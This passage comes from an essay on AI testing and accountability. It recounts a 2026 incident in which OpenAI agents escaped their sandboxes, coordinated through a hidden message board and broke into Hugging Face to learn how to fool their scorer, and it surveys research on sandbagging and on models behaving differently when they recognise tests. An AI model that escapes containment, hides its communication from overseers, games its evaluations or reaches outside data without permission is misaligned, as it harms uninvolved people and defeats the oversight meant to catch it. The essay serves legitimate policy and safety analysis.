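These lawsuits are going ahead, which is evidence against the broad claim that testing displaced liability. It is too early to tell from them whether testing weakens liability, which would happen if judges or juries accepted a red-team report as proof of reasonable care without looking closely at what the team tested.

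### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other people, during a test of how well they could exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents, meaning that they used software tools to pursue a task with little human direction. They were supposed to stay inside sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, without internet access.

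OpenAI was testing the models' capabilities, whereas red-teaming usually tests whether someone can trick them. But governments rely on both kinds of test for evidence about hacking, and Biden's order had demanded test results on four subjects, including software vulnerabilities.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what went wrong in a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. To see the models' full abilities, OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Agents in earlier training runs had discovered that they could use a shared system for installing software to leave notes for one another and reach the internet.

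OpenAI had several chances to notice what its agents were doing. An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents using the board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they decided the evaluation did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, the security team rebuilt the shared system, which happened to erase the board. OpenAI says the leaders of that response did not know about the board or understand why it mattered. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built another board.

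The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July. The timeline in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, is embarrassing for OpenAI, which did not work out that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company publicly disclosed its agents' role on 21 July.

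Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected.

Outsiders also investigated, on OpenAI's terms. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say they worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. Two came from METR and the third from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI could redact their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Forlini adds that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period covers the attack but not the alert on 27 June, which matters most for deciding whether OpenAI should have prevented the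 attack.

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. According to the investigators, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many press reports said the agents were trying to steal the test answers, but the investigators found that they could already produce the answers by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't run the checks the agents were trying to evade, so the attack gained them nothing.

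OpenAI responded by locking away the main model's weights, delaying some training, tightening its sandboxes and increasing its monitoring. It called the incident a "warning shot". These are substantial changes, but OpenAI made them after outsiders had been harmed.

The accountability researchers had mostly worried that tests would find too little. The incident shows that testing a sufficiently capable model can also endanger people who never agreed to take part, a problem few of the researchers discussed. A law that requires testing but doesn't regulate how companies contain the models could increase that danger.

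### California's lawsuit

Attorneys general first sought to secure the evidence. On 3 August, 15 of them demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they told the company to keep everything relating to the intrusion and said it "may have violated State and federal law". Logs that OpenAI kept to study its models could now be used as evidence against it.

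California sued on 16 November. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Rob Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. No court had ruled on these claims when Bonta filed them, and the state makes them "based on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for facts that they believe but may not know first-hand. Some of them overlap with what OpenAI has acknowledged:

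| | What OpenAI has acknowledged | What California alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | It reduced them to measure the models' abilities | It deliberately removed them from models it knew to be dangerous |
| Warning signs | Some early signals could have led to a faster response | It ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped |
| Discovery | Its monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement | It claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it |
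| Public statements | It is strengthening its safeguards | It misled the public by promising secure, closely monitored testing |
| Cooperation | It has worked constructively with the state | It withheld details and supplied mostly public material |

The dispute is therefore more about what OpenAI knew and whether its decisions were reasonable than about what happened. The alert on 27 June could be important. Courts usually treat what employees learn in their jobs as the company's knowledge, so it may not help OpenAI much that the people who handled the July outage hadn't heard about the message board.

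California's complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If these figures are right, voluntary disclosure left out about two-thirds of the cases, which would be unusually direct evidence for the critics' argument that developers decide what the public learns. However, the figures come from one side of a lawsuit, and they don't show how serious the undisclosed incidents were.

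The complaint supports one version of the claim that testing came to count as fulfilling a company's duty. Bonta argues that OpenAI reassured customers and the public by describing its testing as safe and well monitored. If a court agrees, it will have found that OpenAI presented dangerous testing as a safeguard. But the lawsuit also shows that California did not accept those assurances as sufficient.

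Bonta is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Both laws are much older than generative AI, so the lawsuit fits the Zero Trust framework's advice to start with existing laws.

The older laws have limits too. California is seeking up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its company. The maximum total would be only $400,000 if a court treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations, but $5 billion if it counted a million misled users. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and is asking for court orders that would make the company change how it tests.

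Those orders could matter more than the money because they could turn a company's voluntary precautions into duties that a judge can enforce, but they would bind only OpenAI. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told Boone that the lawsuit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. If the industry does share the problem, that is a good argument for a rule covering every developer, which a lawsuit against one company can't provide.

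## How safety researchers' doubts differed

A rule covering every AI developer would probably depend on tests of how dangerous each model is, and AI safety researchers doubted that such tests were good enough. They worry mainly about severe misuse of AI and people losing control of it. Some of them had designed the tests, so they knew the faults in detail. They usually wrote about "evaluations", which include red-teaming and any other test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave.

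In 2023 and 2024, safety researchers worried mainly that a test might make a model look less dangerous than it was. The testers might fail to bring out everything the model could do, or the model might recognise that it was being tested and behave differently.

### Testing for the most a model can do

Apollo Research, a safety organisation in London, told NIST that it focused on whether AI systems could deceive their users or designers. In *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024), Apollo warned that small changes in a test could alter a model's score considerably. One study it cites found that prompt formatting alone changed the accuracy of some widely used models by up to 76 percentage points. Anthropic had reported that changes as trivial as relabelling multiple-choice answers from (A) to (1) shifted scores by about five points.

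Chouldechova and colleagues later made similar complaints about attack success rates, but Apollo also wanted to measure a maximum rather than an average. The pharmacy's customers need to know how often its chatbot gives a wrong dose in ordinary use, whereas someone worried about weapons needs to know the most a model could do for a skilled and determined person. Testers can't establish that maximum by failing to get dangerous help from the model, because someone may find a better way of asking the following week.

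*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) shows how far a test can underestimate a model's abilities. Barnett and Thiergart worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from advanced AI. In an early test, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. Another team, Project Naptime, then gave the same model better software tools, and it exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.

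Suppose a law had required extra security for any model that could exploit half of these flaws. The developer could have cited the 5% result to argue that the law did not apply, although the model was already well over the limit.

Barnett and Thiergart think that testers could still assess misuse, at least in principle, because they only have to find what criminals could find, not everything a model can do. A developer can give testers an advantage over criminals by supplying a version of the model without safety training, or letting them fine-tune it for the dangerous task. The testers lose this advantage if the developer publishes the model's weights or somebody steals them, and they may never have had it over a hostile government's specialists. Barnett and Thiergart considered it extremely likely that the tests of 2024 overlooked important dangers or brought out too little of what models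 could do.

The problem is worse for a model that acts on its own, since it might use abilities that no human tester had discovered. Developers hope to get some warning by testing for "precursor" abilities, easier skills that a model should acquire before the dangerous ones. For example, a developer might check whether a model can break into a practice network, assuming it will learn to do this long before it can escape from the company's real one. Barnett and Thiergart object that a model may not gain the two skills in that order, and that one improvement in training could produce both at once.

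### When a model recognises a test

In 2024, the worry that models would behave differently when tested was still largely a prediction. Barnett and Thiergart wrote that a model might recognise a test of its hacking skills and deliberately do badly, which researchers call "sandbagging". Its developer would then protect it too lightly. They also doubted tests that tempt a model to misbehave when it seems that nobody is watching. These tests can reveal misbehaviour, but a model that behaves well may have seen through the set-up.

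Evidence has accumulated since then. In March 2025, Apollo Research reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 often recognised alignment evaluations, which test whether a model pursues the aims its developers intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey led by Yoshua Bengio, records that experimenters have observed sandbagging. It concludes that current methods do not reliably assess what models can do or how they tend to behave. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that over the previous year some of the most advanced systems had recognised evaluations and changed their behaviour as a result.

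Tests can also overestimate a model's abilities. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that models sometimes find shortcuts to the right answer in multiple-choice tests, which inflates their scores. Underestimates matter more to safety researchers, because a developer who underestimates a danger may take no precautions, which is worse than wasting money on unnecessary ones.

A model doesn't need a plan to deceive anyone for its test results to mislead. It may simply have learned in training that prompts of a certain style call for caution. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) offers a way to describe the effect whatever its cause. In the simplest case, the differential is

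*D* = *u* − *t*,

where *u* is the failure rate when the model takes a task for ordinary use, and *t* is the failure rate when it recognises the same task as a test.

The pharmacy's imaginary test of 3,000 conversations, which put the failure rate at no more than about 0.1%, is reliable only if the chatbot behaved as it would in real ones. If it behaved more safely during the test, *t* could be zero while *u* was 2%, and the company would have 200,000 dangerous answers in 10 million conversations. Running more tests wouldn't help, because they would only measure *t* more precisely.

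*The Evaluation Differential* therefore recommends that when a developer knows its model behaves differently under test, it should state the conditions in which the model was safe instead of claiming that the model is safe in general. This advice is sound but hard to apply fully. To measure *u* before release, testers need conditions that the model can't tell from ordinary use, and these will become harder to create as models improve.

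### How much access an audit needs

If a model's answers can mislead, an auditor needs other evidence. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that auditors should have more than "black-box" access, which only lets them send prompts to a model and read the replies. "White-box" access would also let them examine the model's internal workings and fine-tune it. The researchers also wanted auditors to see documents about how the developer had built and tested the model.

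Fine-tuning matters because it can show why a chatbot refuses a question. A chatbot that won't explain how to make a poison may be unable to, or it may have been trained not to. An auditor with black-box access sees the same refusal in both cases, but one who can train the model to stop refusing can find out which it is. Someone who steals the model's weights can do the same.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum an audit requires. Auditors can easily send a model thousands of prompts, and the developer risks less by allowing this than by handing over the weights. These are good arguments, but they don't show that the minimum is enough. The paper also claims that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. That claim was too strong when the paper was published, and later evidence that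 some models recognise tests makes it hard to defend.

Barnett and Thiergart wanted outside auditors to have the same access as the developer's own staff. The auditors would test the model first, the developer would run its own tests, and the auditors would then review those and follow up. In July 2026 Apollo Research went further, arguing that third parties should routinely assess the training process as well as the finished model.

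### The two sets of doubts compared

Safety researchers and accountability researchers often distrusted the same test results for different reasons. The table gives each side's typical position, though individuals often departed from it.

| | Accountability researchers | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Harm they fear most | Discrimination, false information and loss of rights in everyday use | Help with weapons or hacking, and models that escape human control |
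| Why a clean result misleads | The testers chose the wrong targets, or the harm depends on how institutions use the system | The testers brought out too little, or the model behaved differently under test |
| Who should test | Independent auditors, with a say for the people affected | Independent specialists with deep access to the model |
| What should follow a bad result | A repair, a remedy for those harmed, or an end to that use | Stronger safeguards, a delay, or a halt to development |
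| Preferred remedy | Rights, liability and limits on use | Better tests, tied to thresholds set in advance |

Safety researchers and accountability researchers both wanted independent testers, better access and more disclosure, and neither group wanted developers to use a test as a seal of approval. Barnett and Thiergart wrote that regulations should avoid creating "a false sense of security", which is close to Feffer and colleagues' warning about security theater. CSET introduced a discussion between Apollo's founder, Marius Hobbhahn, and red-teamers from Microsoft and the research organisation MITRE by calling red-teaming "far from a silver bullet".

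Several people belonged to both groups. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who wrote the February 2024 essay on red-teaming with Fazelpour and Belli, also co-wrote the paper on black-box access, as did Hobbhahn and Stephen Casper, a doctoral student in Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT. They presented that paper at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, where many accountability researchers publish.

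Apollo acknowledged that fairness and accountability researchers had years of experience evaluating AI, and cited Raji's work on auditing. Specialists in AI evaluation still thought Apollo had overlooked some history. The *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024) supported Apollo's overall message but also commented on "reinventing the wheel".

Some of the safety researchers' doubts went beyond measurement. In *Reasons to Doubt the Impact of AI Risk Evaluations* (2024), Gabriel Mukobi questioned whether even informative tests would make people safer. Testing a model won't reveal risks that arise outside the AI system, and companies may not keep the commitments they attach to test results. An accountability researcher could have made both of these points. Mukobi added that testing takes money and staff that safety researchers could use for something else.

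Anthropic employs many safety researchers and sells the models they test. In *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024), it conceded that developers had no standard practice for red-teaming and might test for the same danger in different ways, which made it hard to compare the safety of their models. Most of its own red-teaming was in English and from a US perspective. According to Fortune (2024), Anthropic also thought that public events and crowdsourced tests offered much more breadth than depth.

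Accountability researchers had been making the first two criticisms for months, but Anthropic drew milder conclusions from them. It wanted governments to pay for technical standards and independent testing bodies, and to set up a certification process for professional red teams. It also wanted governments to encourage companies to let vetted outsiders test their models, and to state what conditions they must meet before building or releasing more powerful ones. Anthropic did not ask governments to require either practice, and it left companies to set the conditions.

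### One model, tested for weapons and used for hiring

Suppose a developer asks a new model 500 questions about making biological weapons and gets no useful answers. The developer announces the result and releases the model. An employer then builds software on top of it to read job applications and recommend people for interviews.

A safety researcher would ask whether the model lacked the knowledge to answer the 500 questions or refused to answer them. They would also ask whether the testers fine-tuned it and gave it access to scientific tools, as a serious attacker might, and whether it would have answered differently if it had not recognised the test. If the researcher were reassured on these points, they might have little more to say about the hiring software, which has few ways to cause a catastrophe unless the employer also lets it send emails or run programs.

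An accountability researcher could accept the weapons result entirely and still object to the software, because the result is not evidence of how the software will treat applicants. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women with similar qualifications apply, and the software recommends 300 of the men and 200 of the women, the women's rate is two-thirds of the men's. Under a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths is a warning sign of discrimination.

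Even if the model gave better answers, the researcher would still ask whether rejected applicants can get an explanation or an appeal, and perhaps whether an employer should rank people this way at all.

Each group's doubts are useful to the other. Fairness auditors can test hiring software by submitting identical applications under men's and women's names. If the software detected the test, it might treat the pairs equally and still favour men among real applicants. Fairness auditors therefore have a reason to take the safety researchers' evidence seriously, even if their own work doesn't concern weapons. They can avoid the problem by examining the employer's real decisions, but they need a right to see its records.

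Safety researchers can't rely on evidence from real decisions the way accountability researchers can. If an auditor finds unfair rejections after six months, the employer can be made to stop and a court can compensate the applicants, but nobody could responsibly wait six months to see whether a model helps someone start an epidemic. This difference in timing explains much of safety researchers' interest in tests before release. It also explains why accountability researchers thought such tests were the wrong place to look for many everyday harms, which appear only once an institution uses the system.

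The accountability researchers' questions about power also apply to the weapons test. If the developer chose the 500 questions, judged the answers and decided how many useful answers were acceptable, the public has to trust the developer's judgement about a danger to everyone.

### Thresholds or limits on use

Safety researchers generally wanted developers to commit in advance to adding safeguards or stopping if a test showed that a model had reached a set capability threshold, or "red line". Accountability researchers put more weight on rules about use, such as a ban on automated firing, and on the right of injured people to sue.

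A threshold is unreliable if the test behind it is inaccurate. In the buffer overflow example, the model's later score in a single attempt was about 14 times its first score. If tests always understated models' abilities that much, a developer that wanted to stop at a true success rate of 50% would have to stop when it measured about 3.5%. Nobody knows the size of the error beforehand, so Barnett and Thiergart recommended red lines far more cautious than reliable tests would require.

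Safety researchers also expected developers to resist when a model crossed a threshold. A developer would have strong commercial reasons to find a quick, incomplete fix, or to argue that the science of evaluation was too young to justify a delay. The researchers wanted outsiders to be able to verify that developers kept their commitments. AI Now and its allies had argued in much the same way for legal prohibitions over voluntary promises.

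Enforcing a ban on a particular use does not require most of this measurement. An inspector can find out whether a company fires workers automatically without knowing the limits of what the underlying model can do, so the ban can work even while tests are poor.

Rules about how AI is used don't cover what happens before anyone uses the product. Barnett and Thiergart pointed out that a developer could lose control of a powerful model while training it or using it internally. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 happened during a test inside OpenAI. Limits on hiring software or medical chatbots would not have prevented it, and liability could only follow the damage. Dangers like this seem to require some rule about how developers build, test and contain their models.

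Apollo wanted evaluations to become rigorous enough to be "ready for law", partly because a company that lost money when a regulator blocked its model might challenge the test in court. The concern is sensible, but legislators could use it as a reason to delay regulation until evaluations improve. Apollo's own comparison with aviation suggests that they needn't wait. Apollo dates aviation's mature safety standards, backed by statistics and enforcement, to after about 1960, but Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, when the tests were much cruder.

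Safety researchers sometimes proposed more drastic regulation than most accountability researchers did. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart proposed that regulators make developers list and justify every assumption behind their safety tests. A developer that couldn't do so would have to halt development, even if no test had revealed a danger. This would put the burden of proof on the company, as the Zero Trust framework from AI Now and its allies also would. However, the proposal would not help job applicants rejected by an AI system.

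### METR's reviews of Anthropic

By September 2026, some safety researchers thought that people were discussing how to enforce such commitments before the science was ready. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worried that people were "putting the cart before the horse" in discussing how outsiders might verify companies' promises and audit their safety policies. Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in for METR but was writing in a personal capacity, noted that no settled methods existed for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies reported good results on alignment tests, but outsiders could hardly tell whether training had made the models safer or had only taught them to do well on the tests. Cotra wanted companies to publish the evidence so that people could develop standards without relying on private judgements.

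In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. Its main disagreement was that the model's ability to recognise tests might weaken the assessment. In May METR published a review of another report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion.

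Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that undetected severe and widespread misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds. It listed several weaknesses in this argument, including the possibility that its models recognised tests more often than it believed.

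Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

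This is the safety researchers' central worry applied to a real company. It also exposes a weakness in METR's reassurance that the risk was low because the models could not do enough damage. That reassurance depended on an estimate of the most damage they could do, which Barnett and Thiergart had argued tests can't establish. METR did not contradict them, because it offered a best guess rather than a guarantee. But the guess will become less reassuring with each more capable model unless the evidence about alignment and safeguards also improves.

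The terms of the October review would have worried an accountability researcher. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or blocked its publication. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing its comments, none of which altered their conclusions. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting such a critical review appear, but readers of other reviews can't know whether a veto made the reviewers more cautious.

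METR next assessed a different question, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It had much better access this time, but the public saw less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster, which is a serious reason if rapid progress is itself a danger. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers knew that important evidence was missing but had to trust METR about what it showed.

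A companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows how hard it can be to apply a threshold even with good access. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research by then. Anthropic had written that threshold and had updated it since its previous risk report. METR could publish its doubts, but as a private organisation it could not make Anthropic act on them.
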